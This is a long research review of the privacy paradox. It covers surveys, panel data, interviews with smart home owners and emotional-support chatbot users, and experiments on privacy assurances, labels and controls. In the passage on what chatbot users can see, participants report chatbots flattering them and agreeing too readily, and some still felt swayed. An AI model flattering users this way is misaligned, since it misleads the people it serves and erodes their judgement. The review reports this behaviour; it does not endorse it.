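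Even a correct estimate of the direct effect would not have settled whether concern affects behaviour, because concern can also reduce disclosure by making people intend to disclose less. The simple correlation between concern and disclosure in Yu and colleagues' own data was −0.063, which is tiny but statistically significant. Perceived risk had a stronger correlation with disclosure, −0.165, and Dienlin and Sun thought it should count as evidence too. They also objected that Yu and colleagues drew causal conclusions from questionnaires mostly given at a single point in time, and left out details others would need to check the work, such as the result of each study.

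Dienlin and Sun then proposed treating any correlation between −0.05 and 0.05 as too small to matter. The whole interval from Baruh and colleagues lies outside that range, so it counts against the paradox. The interval from Yu and colleagues runs from −0.12 to about −0.01 and overlaps the range, so by this standard it rules out only that worried people share meaningfully more. A second method gave a stronger result, with the same data about four times as likely if there is a small negative correlation as if there is none. That is moderate evidence, and Dienlin and Sun said they could not assess the quality of the underlying data. Dienlin also disclosed that most of his own earlier studies had produced evidence against the paradox.

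Both meta-analyses have been cited in a debate over whether privacy concern and behaviour are correlated at all, but a nonzero correlation is only weak evidence against the privacy paradox. The surveys make it hard to argue that concern and behaviour are unrelated. They don't rule out the weaker claim that most worried people behave much like everybody else.

### Following the same people over time

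Dienlin, Masur and Trepte used a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, to examine what happens when someone becomes more worried about privacy. Comparing worried people with unworried people can't show this, because the two groups may differ in other ways. They analysed data from 1,403 respondents from a representative sample of the German population, in three waves six months apart between May 2014 and May 2015. Respondents rated their concern about institutions, intelligence services and strangers obtaining their information. They also reported how often they disclosed ten kinds of information online, including their names and medical details, and how sensible they thought it was to disclose each kind. The researchers called this last measure an attitude.

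The table shows the standardised effects. The first column compares people with one another. The second uses data from the first wave and shows whether people who were above their own average on one measure were also above or below their own average on the other. The last shows whether a change in the first measure predicted a change in the second measure six months later.

| | Between people | Within a person, same wave | Within a person, six months later |
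|---|---|---|---|
| Concern and sharing | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Concern and favourable attitude to sharing | −0.31 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Favourable attitude and sharing | 0.66 | 0.15 | about 0 (not significant) |

Dienlin and colleagues found that people who were more worried about privacy shared slightly less than others, and that people shared slightly less than usual when they were more worried than usual. They detected no effect six months later. Worry may act faster than that, or its lasting effect may be too small for a study of this size to detect. They also cite search records from after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance. Searches about privacy and privacy tools rose, then fell back to their earlier level after two weeks. This fits the prediction that a publicised failure leads to a short burst of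 checking, although searching for a privacy tool is very different from testing a company's claim.

The effects are small enough to leave room for doubt. Almost all psychological measures correlate slightly with one another, and Dienlin and colleagues accept that this might explain some of their findings. They also relied on people's own reports of what they disclosed, which are often inaccurate for routine behaviour. The analysis included only 1,403 of the 3,278 people who completed the first wave. These were the people who kept answering, used the internet and gave usable responses, and their average age was 54.

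### How the measure changes the answer

Asking people how concerned they are "with online privacy" may produce different results from asking whether they worry about intelligence services analysing their data. *Understanding the effects of conceptual and analytical choices on 'finding' the privacy paradox* (Masur, 2023) examined how much such choices affect results. Masur used representative surveys of the 27 EU member states from 2011, 2015 and 2019, each with roughly 9,000 to 11,400 people. He ran many defensible analyses on the same data and compared the results.

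Whether concern predicted disclosure, and how strongly, depended on the measure of concern, the control variables and the respondents' ages. Two researchers could therefore have analysed the same survey honestly and disagreed about whether the privacy paradox exists. The link between concern and the use of privacy settings on social media was more consistent, and it grew stronger over the years. Perhaps changing a setting is a more direct response to worry than withholding information, since people often have to disclose an address or phone number to get what they want.

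*Privacy calculus, privacy paradox, and context collapse* (Masur and Ranzini, 2025) reports close replications of three influential studies. About two thirds of the original effects were again significant and in the same direction, but the negative link between concern and disclosure became positive. More worried people shared more, possibly because people who share a lot have more to worry about. Here too, the strength of the link depended on the choice of analysis, so researchers can't assume that −0.13 holds for other products.

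The largest recent synthesis, Luu and Harrison's *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns* (2026), also examines where concern comes from. It combined 305 empirical papers from three decades and found that people's circumstances matter more than their age, gender or personality. The assurances people receive, how much control they feel they have and how sensitive the information is were among the strongest influences. If assurances reduce concern, some people are unworried because they received assurances and believed them.

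### Why worry changes so little

One explanation is that people weigh the drawbacks of disclosing information against the benefits, which researchers call the privacy calculus. They may sincerely dislike losing privacy but want the service more. In Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler's survey of Gmail users, described by Solove, respondents rated the automated scanning of their email 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness on average. Yet only about 35 per cent would pay anything for a version without scanning, and those who would offered a median of $15 a year.

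The benefit people get from giving a company their data may be another form of privacy. Wittes and Liu (2016), in *The Privacy Paradox*, point out that many teenagers and adults look up medical information and pornography online because they would rather have companies track them than face people they know. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of a relative about an embarrassing symptom makes the same choice. A survey that counts only what this person disclosed to the company would record a deliberate attempt to keep a secret as carelessness.

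The privacy calculus explains less well why people keep making trades they say are bad. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 81 per cent of American respondents thought the risks of companies collecting data about them outweighed the benefits. If they were acting on that judgement, we would expect many to have stopped using the services. But they may have judged data collection without counting the value of the email or maps they got in return.

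Missing information is a second possible explanation, and the one closest to unverified trust. In a 2005 survey by Joseph Turow and colleagues, 75 per cent of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other websites and companies. Kirsten Martin found that people thought a privacy notice protected them more than it did, and that they read their own expectations into it. Chris Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban found that consumers who seemed relaxed about privacy were more likely to believe in legal protections that did not exist. After learning the truth, these consumers made choices closer to those of people who had been worried all along.

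So some of what looks like indifference is false belief, but knowledge is not enough to make everyone act. Baruh and colleagues found that people who knew more about privacy took more protective measures. However, a 2019 study of smartphone apps, also in Solove's review, found that participants with technical backgrounds were still unwilling to pay for privacy.

Many experimental researchers have preferred a third explanation, present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards too much weight. A service is useful today, but the harm from handing over data may come years later or never. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, argues that uncertainty about the risk can produce the same behaviour in someone without this bias.

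In a simplified version of his example, someone can have $100 today or $150 in a year, from a firm that she thinks is equally likely to go bankrupt within the year or to last forever. The later payment is worth $75 on average, so she takes the $100. If the choice is instead between $100 in a year and $150 in two years, the first is worth $50 on average and the second $75, because a firm that survives the first year will also survive the second. She therefore chooses to wait. She took the option that was worth more in both cases, even though she looks impatient about the present and patient about the future.

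Cofone ran an online field experiment on disclosure to separate the two explanations, present bias and uncertainty. People who know that they give in to temptation should be willing to pay to bind themselves in advance, while people who are unsure of the risks should be willing to pay for the chance to change their minds later. Participants' choices favoured flexibility, which supports uncertainty. The result is weaker evidence against present bias than it seems, because people who underestimate how easily they give in to temptation also see no reason to bind themselves.

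### Resignation

Other researchers think many people keep using products they distrust because protecting their privacy seems futile or too burdensome. In 2019, Nora Draper and Turow published the best-known version of this idea, which they called "digital resignation", and argued that companies encourage it. A resigned user may be very worried about privacy and still do nothing, so this explanation predicts a weak link between concern and behaviour without assuming that people are confused or insincere.

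In focus groups of young adults, Hargittai and Marwick (2016), in *What Can I Really Do?*, found that participants understood the privacy risks, cared about them and took at least some precautions. But participants felt they could not control information once they had shared it, partly because companies' practices were opaque and partly because other people could expose them. Solove considers resignation rational because thousands of organisations may combine and analyse a person's data over many years, and nobody can learn enough about all of them to manage the risk.

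Focus groups can show that some people feel resigned about privacy, but not how common this attitude is or how much behaviour it explains. Some people may say that nothing can be done because it excuses them from trying. A stronger test would offer resigned users a protective step that is easy and clearly works. If they took it, a sense of futility had probably held them back.

### Solove's objection to the question

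Solove thinks none of these explanations is needed, because there is no paradox. People who say they value privacy are expressing a general view, which may include the privacy of others and the kind of society they want, but when they give a shop their address they are judging the risk of one disclosure to one recipient. They can value privacy highly and still think that risk is low, perhaps because they expect the shop to use the address only for delivery. Nor do they give up every other claim to privacy by handing it over.

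He illustrates this with a study of social media profiles by Zeynep Tufekci. Many participants disclosed their religion, politics or sexual orientation but were more protective of their phone numbers and addresses. The odds of giving a phone number were three times as high for men as for women, even after Tufekci controlled for concern about privacy. Women were probably trying to avoid unwanted attention, a specific danger that a question about "online privacy" would not measure.

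The surveys give this argument considerable support. In the German panel, sharing had a correlation of only −0.09 with general concern, but 0.66 with people's view of whether sharing was sensible. *Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 studies of the privacy calculus. Of the studies that found no significant link between perceived costs and disclosure, 66 per cent had measured the two in ways that did not match, for instance by asking about different kinds of privacy, compared with 32 per cent of the studies that found a link.

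The 0.66 figure probably overstates the point, though. The German researchers asked about the same ten kinds of information in both sets of questions, and people who disclose something every day may say that doing so is sensible in order to justify themselves. And if, as Solove argues, a general concern need not show up in any particular choice, it is hard to say what evidence would show that someone's concern was shallow.

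### What carries over to AI

General worry about AI will probably be a poor predictor of who uses it. In the closest precedent, Baruh and colleagues found that concern did not predict the use of social networks. Worry might have slightly more effect on what people type into a chatbot, or on whether they opt out of having their conversations used for training. The German panel gives no reason to expect a measurable effect half a year after a rise in worry, though that study measured only the sharing of information.

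A person who opts out of having her data used to train AI models is relying on a promise she has not checked, like the buyer who pays extra for an encrypted camera. The surveys count the use of a privacy setting as protection, but they do not show whether the setting worked.

Users who worry that a model will be misused or behave recklessly don't even have a setting they can change. Someone who fears that a chatbot will help a stranger build a weapon doesn't reduce that danger by withholding her own medical history, and she barely reduces it by giving up the product. The link between worry and use should therefore be even weaker here than for privacy worries.

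Research gives little support to commentators' long-standing claim that people who trade data for small rewards do not value privacy. It also gives little support to a similar argument that an AI company might make, that hundreds of millions of users would not return every week if they had serious doubts about safety. Nor does continued use show that people believe what the company tells them. Suppose four people use the same chatbot every day and all worry about their data. The first thinks the help is worth the risk. The second wrongly believes that the law forbids the company to keep her conversations. The third does not know how large the risk is. The fourth assumes that the company is lying about deletion and sees no point in resisting. Only the second is relying on a false belief about her protection, and the fourth would not be surprised by proof that the company kept the data. All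 four could give the same answer on a five-point scale of concern, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to ask for their reasons.

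## Interviews with device owners and chatbot users

Zheng and colleagues interviewed eleven people in eight American households between November 2016 and February 2017, and found that smart home owners trust manufacturers without checking. Later interviews with device owners and with people who confide in chatbots support much of this finding, but many of the people interviewed relied on companies they did not trust.

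### Eleven smart home owners

Zheng and colleagues recruited participants through flyers, mailing lists and word of mouth. They left the words "privacy" and "security" out of their advertisements to avoid attracting people who already worried about either. From twelve responses, they chose the eight households with more than two devices. In video calls of 30 to 60 minutes, participants showed the interviewer their devices and then discussed what data the devices collected, who might see it and whether they would take steps to protect it.

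The participants were 23 to 45 years old, fairly affluent and technically skilled. Seven of the eight households included someone with a background in computer science or the technology industry, and one participant was an expert on smart home devices.

Ten of the eleven interviewees did not mind manufacturers collecting and analysing their data, mainly because they expected better products in return. Six accepted advertisers having the data too, but all were wary of the government. The one person who objected to collection by manufacturers had built his own home automation system to avoid commercial products. But he said that anonymous collection would not concern him, and that he was tempted by a commercial smart thermostat.

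All the participants said they had done significant research before buying, and they chose devices based on online reviews and the brand's reputation. But a typical review contains little about whether a company encrypts or anonymises data, and the participants could not confirm that the companies did either. One woman avoided the cheapest products and assumed that established brands had better security. Another said of the hubs that connected her devices, "I assume the hubs are doing some magic." Many also trusted familiar makers of lights and household appliances, although those firms had little experience with connected products. This fits the prediction that people rely more on a familiar name than on evidence when they decide whether to believe an assurance.

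Lack of skill can't fully explain why these owners did not check, since nearly every household had somebody who knew about computers. The owners' explanation was that they trusted the manufacturers not to do anything malicious. However, the interviewer asked everyone the same five questions, and none was about whether they had ever checked a manufacturer's claims. The finding that owners did not check comes from other parts of the conversations, so it is better evidence that they assumed the protections existed than that none of them had ever looked.

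Several owners saw nothing to check because they doubted that devices without a camera or microphone posed any privacy risk. One man said that a thermostat detects only the temperature of the house. Researchers have shown that data from such devices can reveal when people are home or asleep. An owner who doesn't know this has little reason to wonder what the manufacturer does with the readings.

Zheng and colleagues warned against treating their participants as representative of device owners. All the participants lived in the United States, where people may be more willing than Europeans to accept companies collecting their data. The researchers also found it hard to separate views on privacy from views on security and safety, and they did not study threats from other members of the household. They were unsure what owners would do if a manufacturer broke their trust. Some might take control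 of their own privacy, but others might start trusting a regulator instead.

### Reputation, necessity and self-interest

People can mean different things when they say they trust a company. Zheng and colleagues' participants mostly relied on reputation. Tabassum, Kosinski and Lipford (2019), in *I don't own the data*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 23 smart home users, who were uncertain what manufacturers did with their data. Knowledge of their devices had little influence on how these users protected themselves, and their experiences with organisations and other kinds of computing mattered more.

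*Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) compared 17 users of smart speakers, such as Amazon's Echo, with 17 people who had considered buying one and decided against it. The users kept a diary for a week in July 2017 before the researchers interviewed them at home. One of them had used Google's products for years and could find no instance of the company breaking their trust. Customers would probably not notice if the company misused their recordings, which weakens this as evidence that Google can be trusted.

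Lau and colleagues also found that users trusted the speaker companies mainly because they could not use a speaker otherwise. Elsewhere in the paper they put more weight on users' good experiences with these companies, and both explanations may be right for different people. Someone who wants a speaker may persuade herself that the company is reliable because doubting it would be unpleasant. If she uses the speaker without believing this, she relies on the company but does not trust it, like a customer who dislikes the only broadband provider available to her.

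Six of the 17 users either had never thought about giving up privacy for convenience or deliberately avoided thinking about it. One woman said she was afraid to look into how much companies knew about her. She had not stopped wondering, as someone with the unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes would have, but was worried and did not want to hear the answer. Making it easier to check would not help her much, since she is afraid of what she might learn.

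Two of the speaker users trusted the company to protect their data only because doing so was in its interest. One of them reasoned that a company that broke a binding contract could lose its business. A smart home owner interviewed by Zheng and colleagues similarly argued that people would stop using the devices if companies failed to protect their privacy. This reasoning is an informal version of the vendor's calculation, but it leaves out the chance that nobody discovers the broken promise. Some companies also earn money from the data they collect, so their interests may favour breaking the promise.

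Bad news should affect these users in different ways. A scandal would undermine trust that rests on reputation, but it might make no difference to someone who feels she has to use the product. A large fine might even reassure a user who counts on the company's self-interest, because it would show that breaking promises costs companies money.

### Owners who distrust the company

Two years after Zheng and colleagues' interviews, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology heard much more suspicion. *Research Report: User Perceptions of Smart Home Privacy and Security* (Haney, Furman and Acar, 2020) describes interviews with 40 smart home users in and around Washington, DC, between February and June 2019. Several did not trust what manufacturers said about data collection. One man doubted companies' integrity and thought they used whatever data they could get, even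 if they denied collecting it. Another doubted big corporations' ability and thought they could not protect data even if they promised to. Both men still owned several smart devices.

These interviews don't show that trust collapsed between 2017 and 2019, because the two groups were small and lived in different places, and the later interviews included more detailed questions about where data went and who controlled it. Several participants also mentioned well-known data breaches at other companies, which seem to have lowered their opinion of companies in general.

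Many of the 40 took precautions. Seventeen used passwords or similar protections, and 16 limited what microphones and cameras could pick up, for example by keeping them out of certain rooms. Seven chose products with strong privacy features or from vendors they trusted. Keeping a camera out of the bedroom works whatever the manufacturer does, but buying from a trusted vendor still means relying on the vendor's assurances.

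One of the 40 did monitor his devices. He put them on a separate part of his home network and regularly examined the traffic leaving it, which came to six megabytes on the day before his interview. Much of it was encrypted, which protects owners from eavesdroppers but also makes it harder for them to check on the manufacturer. He could see the traffic's volume and some of its types, but not all of its contents or what the manufacturer did with the data. Most owners will never see such traffic unless somebody shows it to them, as researchers have done in experiments.

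One non-user in Lau and colleagues' study had also considered monitoring a smart speaker with a firewall, but decided that it would take too much work, money and vigilance. This is the clearest example in these interviews of someone weighing what a check would require. The person went without the speaker, much as Akerlof's suspicious buyers refuse to pay a good car's price. Eight of the 17 non-users avoided smart speakers because of privacy concerns.

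Others gave up resisting. One speaker user had taken great care to avoid the big technology companies' services but found this so inconvenient that he or she bought a Google phone and reinstalled everything. Eight of Haney and colleagues' interviewees expressed similar resignation, believing that their data were already available elsewhere and that they could do nothing about it. A more common reason for not worrying, which came up in 24 cases, was the belief that nobody would want their information.

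Even an easy protective step, such as pressing a smart speaker's mute button, may not appeal to resigned users. Eleven of the 17 users in Lau and colleagues' study knew about the button, but only two used it, one of them mainly to stop a child playing with the speaker. Both doubted that it switched off the microphone, and one pointed out that the only evidence was that the speaker stopped responding. Nine users' first instinct was to unplug the speaker instead, and one explained that she understood how electricity works but not what the button did. Unplugging doesn't depend on the company's word, but it makes the speaker useless. Four users objected that walking over to press the button defeats the purpose of a hands-free device.

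Some users mistook an assurance for verification. Amazon and Google let owners listen to recordings of their past commands, and three users took these logs as proof that the speaker recorded nothing else. One non-user doubted this because the log might leave out other recordings. The doubt was justified, since the company decides what appears in the log. An AI developer's long report on its own tests has the same weakness, because the developer decides what to include.

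### Are smart devices worse?

Owners may protect themselves less when a device is new to them. For *Privacy is the Boring Bit* (2017), Williams, Nurse and Creese interviewed 40 members of the public in January and February 2017, each about a device they owned. Some owned smart devices, such as fitness trackers, and others owned laptops, desktops or tablets. The researchers scored each person from 1 to 5 on how strongly they objected to someone deleting, sharing, monitoring or selling their data. They also scored protective action, based on whether the person had set a password, read the privacy policy and adjusted the settings.

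The researchers counted a person as showing the privacy paradox if their action score was at least two points below their opinion score. Thirteen of the 40 participants did, and ten of those 13 owned smart devices. Owners of smart devices cared less about their data than the other participants, but they also did less to protect it. One owner said they had wanted to explore the interesting functions and that "privacy is the boring bit". When the researchers asked why people in general behave this way, 28 of the 40 mentioned a lack of awareness.

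The result is only suggestive, because it depends on the researchers' judgement of how strongly people felt and on the choice of two points as the threshold. In an online survey of 170 people reported in the same paper, owners of smart devices were also more likely to have bought something they rated badly for privacy (15 per cent against 9 per cent), but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

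Like the surveys of privacy behaviour, the scores provide little evidence about whether people check vendors' claims, because a person could get full marks for protective action without checking any.

### Chatbot users and their data

The most detailed interviews about AI assurances are with people who use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. These users have more at stake than a thermostat owner because they may tell the chatbot about a trauma or a mental illness. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 such users in the United States in August and September 2024 for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*.

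Seven of the 21 interviewees believed that health regulations such as HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records, covered their conversations. HIPAA applies only to certain healthcare providers and their business associates, and most chatbot companies are neither. One woman had signed confidentiality documents with her therapists and wrongly assumed that ChatGPT's terms, which she had accepted with a click, promised the same confidentiality. Reading the terms might have corrected her, but 13 of the 21 said they never read privacy policies.

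Kwesi and colleagues argue that people mistook the chatbots' human-like empathy for human-like accountability. That may be part of the explanation, but the study had no comparison group using a less human-like product. Turow's survey also showed that false beliefs about legal protection were common among website users long before chatbots could hold a conversation.

Eleven participants thought the companies that make chatbots were mainly responsible for protecting users' data, while six named users and four named the government. Holding a company responsible does not mean trusting it. One of the six who named users thought neither the government nor the people behind AI cared about her. Participants who named the companies may have done so because they thought the companies were failing.

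Eleven participants took no precautions. Kwesi and colleagues do not say how many of them were also among the eleven who held the companies responsible. Some of those who took no precautions trusted the manufacturer. Five thought protection was pointless, five hoped their data would help improve AI for others, and seven cared more about immediate relief than about possible harm later. These reasons overlap, and most also appear among device owners. The wish to help improve AI resembles the smart home owners' acceptance of data collection in return for better products.

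Chatbot users seem to continue out of necessity more than device owners do. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots at least weekly for emotional support, and followed some of them through diaries, focus groups and further interviews in a six-month study. Many had turned to a chatbot because therapy was too expensive or because they did not want to burden their friends. They knew about the risks and continued anyway. One woman reasoned that if the company was going to use her data in any case, she might as well benefit. Vecchione and colleagues therefore warn against treating continued use as evidence of trust.

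Several participants in this study chose Anthropic's Claude over OpenAI's ChatGPT because of the privacy protections Anthropic described at the time. One used Claude almost exclusively for mental health, citing ChatGPT's reputation and Anthropic's better protections. These participants compared the companies' terms, which is more than most users do, but they still relied on a promise they could not check, like a worried buyer who pays extra for an encrypted camera. Their choices support the suggestion that assurances appeal most to people who care about privacy.

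Other users doubt the assurances even as they act on them. One woman whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed had switched off the use of her messages for training ChatGPT, but she was not sure OpenAI was honest about it. The same group found similar doubts in a later, larger study, *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They asked 354 American users to imagine a new chatbot with a particular privacy control, rate how the control would affect their willingness to use the chatbot, and explain their answers in writing. Each participant did this for four of nine controls. The researchers told them to assume that each control was available exactly as described, but participants often doubted that it would work as promised.

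Controls for deleting conversations or accounts had the largest positive effect, ahead of processing conversations only on the user's device and opting out of training, both of which participants found hard to understand. Yet deletion is among the hardest promises for a user to check. A user could at least partly test local processing by disconnecting the device from the internet and seeing whether the chatbot still answered. People seem to have preferred a control they understood, even though they could have tested local processing more easily. Participants rated imaginary chatbots, so the ratings don't show which controls people would use, but they do suggest that an assurance can attract customers who don't fully believe it.

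### What chatbot users can see for themselves

Chatbot users can protect themselves in a way that camera owners can't, by deciding what to reveal in each message. Ten of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed withheld or disguised personal details or took technical precautions. One woman asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. Like unplugging a speaker, disguising details doesn't depend on the company keeping a promise, but Kwesi and colleagues thought it would probably not be enough to protect people.

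Users also see how a chatbot behaves. Participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study noticed that chatbots flattered them and agreed with them too readily. Some wrote instructions telling the chatbot to stop, asked it for counterarguments or compared its answers with those of other chatbots. A man who had created a romantic companion with ChatGPT noticed its personality change when OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o. These users were gathering evidence about the product that did not come from the company, though none had set out to verify a company's assurance.

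This supports the idea that people who install a device and forget about it are a poor guide to how chatbot users will treat assurances about a model's behaviour. But users may judge that behaviour poorly. Some participants who recognised the flattery still felt swayed by it, and a user who enjoys being agreed with may not notice when the chatbot is wrong.

These studies contain almost no evidence about whether people believe developers who say they have tested their safeguards, because the researchers asked mainly about data. A user who trusts a company's reputation on privacy may also trust it on testing, and a resigned user may doubt both. But someone who thinks her data are not interesting enough to steal has no similar reason to feel safe from a stranger who uses the model to cause harm.

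### What small samples can show

Interviews can show that a reason exists and how people connect it to their behaviour, but not how common it is. Ten of the eleven smart home owners did not mind manufacturers collecting their data. If the eleven had been a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for all owners would run from 59 to nearly 100 per cent. For the seven out of 21 chatbot users who believed in legal protection, it would run from 15 to 57 per cent. None of these samples was random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

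Small samples can also miss rare behaviour. If one owner in 40 monitored the traffic from their devices, the chance that a random sample of eleven would include no such person is (39/40)¹¹, or about 76 per cent. Zheng and colleagues' finding that owners do not verify is therefore compatible with a small minority who do. Eleven interviews also cannot show whether an "informed minority" of customers is keeping companies honest.

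Device owners and chatbot users both expressed trust in familiar companies, the belief that nobody would want their data, and a sense of futility. These reasons recurred in interviews that different teams held years apart, which is more persuasive than any single count. But the studies also share weaknesses. Most participants were American volunteers, the device owners in particular tended to be well educated, and nearly all the evidence is self-reported.

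How researchers chose participants probably also affected how much trust they found. Apart from Lau and colleagues' non-users, the people in the device studies owned the products they discussed, and the chatbot studies admitted only regular users. These groups left out anyone who had refused to buy a device or stopped using chatbots out of distrust. The eight people who rejected smart speakers over privacy show that such refusals happen, so interviews with current users probably make the public look more trusting than it is.

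## Experiments on assurances, labels and revealed evidence

Interviewees can explain why they trust a company, but they may not know what would change their behaviour. Experimenters can test this by giving some people an assurance, a label or evidence and comparing them with people who received something else. Most of the experiments below concern privacy, and several found that people responded to details that had little to do with how well their data were protected.

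### Small costs and irrelevant reassurance

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built an experiment into the launch of a digital currency project, in which thousands of students chose a digital wallet. Their choice affected how exposed they were to surveillance by companies, the government and the public. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in 2017, compares these choices with what the students said about privacy.

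A small incentive sharply reduced the share of the students who protected their friends' privacy. The wallets appeared in random order, and the order affected which one students adopted, often against their stated preferences. Reassuring information that was irrelevant to the choice also made students more willing to give up data. More information about the trade-offs did not bring their choices into line with their stated preferences.

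The privacy calculus does not easily explain the effect of the order, because moving a wallet up a list changes neither the benefits nor the drawbacks of disclosure. Perhaps many students cared about privacy in general but saw little difference between these wallets, and so had little reason not to take the first one.

The effect of the reassurance is more relevant to vendors' assurances, because a company that can persuade people with an irrelevant statement has less reason to pay for the protection that would make a relevant one true. The result fits the prediction that people respond more to what they can easily see than to the quality of the evidence, although the experiment measured students' choices, not their beliefs.

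*Designing Consent*, a field experiment with cookie banners, also found that putting options behind extra clicks strongly shifted choices towards whatever was easier to reach. When the design did not steer them, users accepted all cookies more than half of the time. Many users dismissed the banner without choosing anything. The share of chatbot users who opt out of having their conversations used for training may therefore depend as much on where the switch is as on how much they trust the company.

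The price people put on privacy depends on how researchers ask. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2010), in *What is privacy worth?*, found that people's valuations varied markedly with the order in which they considered different offers. They also found an endowment effect, meaning that people demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. The Gmail survey that Solove describes asked users about buying protection they did not have, so it probably produced lower valuations than a survey asking what they would accept to give that protection up.

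Assurances can make people more guarded. *Misplaced Confidences*, by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, cites earlier research in which assurances of privacy made people "clam up", while the informal feel of a survey led them to reveal more, even though it should have made them more careful. An assurance may remind people of a danger they weren't thinking about, which could end what Nguyen calls the unquestioning attitude that the assurance was supposed to support. A developer that talks constantly about safety might therefore make some users more suspicious and reassure others, depending on how worried they already were.

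### When more control leads to more disclosure

A privacy setting is itself an assurance that users decide who sees their information. Brandimarte and colleagues ran three experiments with students to test how this sense of control affects what people reveal.

In the first experiment, researchers offered 132 students snacks to answer 40 questions about their lives, supposedly for a new campus networking site. Students could skip any question. The researchers told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a randomly chosen half. Students in the second group faced half the risk of exposure, but they answered only 61.5 per cent of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8 per cent in the first group.

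Brandimarte and colleagues think the lottery took away the students' sense of control over publication. The lottery also halved the possible benefit of creating a profile, so students might have made less effort. But the two groups wrote about the same amount in answer to open-ended questions, which suggests the lottery group had not lost interest.

The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience. Half the participants read that only students would have access to the site, and the other half that faculty members would too. Faculty access made participants clearly less willing to answer intrusive questions when publication depended on the lottery, but made much less difference when publication was certain. Participants also worried more about privacy when a lottery would decide whether other students saw their profile than when both students and faculty were certain to have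 access.

In the third experiment, 134 students were asked ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. The researchers said they intended to publish the anonymous answers in a research bulletin. In one group, answering a question counted as permission to publish the answer. A second group ticked one box to give permission for all their answers, and a third ticked a separate box for each question. Everyone could prevent publication by leaving a question blank, so the boxes mainly made the students' control more obvious. Yet the share of questions that students answered and agreed to publish was about 25 percentage points higher with a single box than with no box, and 36 points higher with a box for each question.

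Another group could also allow publication of their gender, age and country of birth, which would make them much easier to identify. All of them agreed to this. They were about as willing to publish sensitive answers as students who had a single box and whose personal details would stay private.

People who control the release of information seem to pay less attention to what others can do with it afterwards, and the same could happen with chatbots. A user who switches off training on her conversations still depends on the company to store them securely and delete them on time. If the switch makes her feel safe enough to confide much more, she could end up more exposed than she would be without it. In Kwesi and colleagues' later study, people said that some privacy controls would make them more willing to use an imaginary chatbot. This is consistent with that possibility but doesn't show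 that they would reveal more to a real one.

These students were dealing with university researchers, and most had little to lose. Brandimarte and colleagues also accept that there is no objective standard for how much the students should have revealed. They infer poor judgement because students reacted to features that did not affect their risk, and either ignored some that did or reacted to them in the wrong way.

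### Labels that shoppers can see

Privacy information is more likely to affect a purchase if shoppers see it while they are choosing. In 2011 Janice Tsai and colleagues reported an experiment with a shopping search engine that summarised each shop's own privacy policy. Participants tended to buy from shops whose policies protected privacy better, and some paid more to do so. This suggests that some people will act on their privacy concerns when comparing shops takes almost no effort, as the economic account predicts. The summaries made the shops' assurances easier to read, but nobody had verified that the shops kept them.

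After interviewing privacy experts, Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues designed a similar label for connected devices. It tells buyers what a device senses, why it collects the data and whether the company shares the data with third parties. *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes two other studies by Emami-Naeini's group. In an online survey, people said they were more willing to buy devices if they knew that their data would not be retained or shared. In interviews with people who had already bought devices, most said that privacy and security had not been a major consideration.

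The difference is not surprising, since a survey about privacy makes people think about privacy and a shop usually doesn't. So stated willingness to pay for a protective label probably overstates the label's effect on sales. The two promises that appealed to respondents are also hard for an owner to check, even by monitoring network traffic.

### Showing owners their devices' traffic

A label is a company's description of a device, while network traffic is evidence of what the device does. Seeing that evidence may reassure or alarm owners, depending on what they believed before. In a laboratory study that Khatun and colleagues cite, about 30 per cent of users wrongly believed that their smart home did not collect personal information such as their name or date of birth. But 58 per cent thought their device stored their data forever, when it deleted the data after a time.

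Khatun and colleagues used IoT Inspector, a free program that monitors a home network, to study how owners react to such evidence. The program shows which internet domains each device contacts, including advertising and tracking services, where those domains are and how often the device communicates with them. Participants came from a waiting list of people who wanted to use the program. After installing it, 152 agreed to take part and answered a first survey. Once they had looked at their own devices' traffic for at least five minutes, the program asked them to complete a second survey. The results cover only the 35 people who did.

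Before seeing the report, 15 of the 35 participants disagreed that their devices kept their best interests in mind when handling their data, 11 agreed and nine did neither. Afterwards, 28 agreed that most of their expectations were confirmed. At least eight of the 15 who had disagreed must be among those 28. For them, "confirmation" may have meant that the devices were as bad as they had thought.

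This matters because Khatun and colleagues treat the answer as a measure of confirmed trust. They based their predictions on expectation-confirmation theory, the idea that people who find that a product meets their expectations become more satisfied and keep using it. People who trusted their devices more at the start did report more confirmation, but cynics could also use the question to say that they had been right. In the second study, the question fitted the other questions about confirmed trust so poorly that the researchers dropped it from the analysis.

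The study measured satisfaction by asking whether the benefits of using the devices could offset the risks of disclosing information, which is close to the privacy calculus. People were more likely to think the devices were worth the risk if the report had confirmed their expectations, and people who thought so were more likely to intend to keep using them. The standardised effects were 0.41 and 0.40, so in each case a rise of one standard deviation in the first measure went with a rise of about 0.4 standard deviations in the second.

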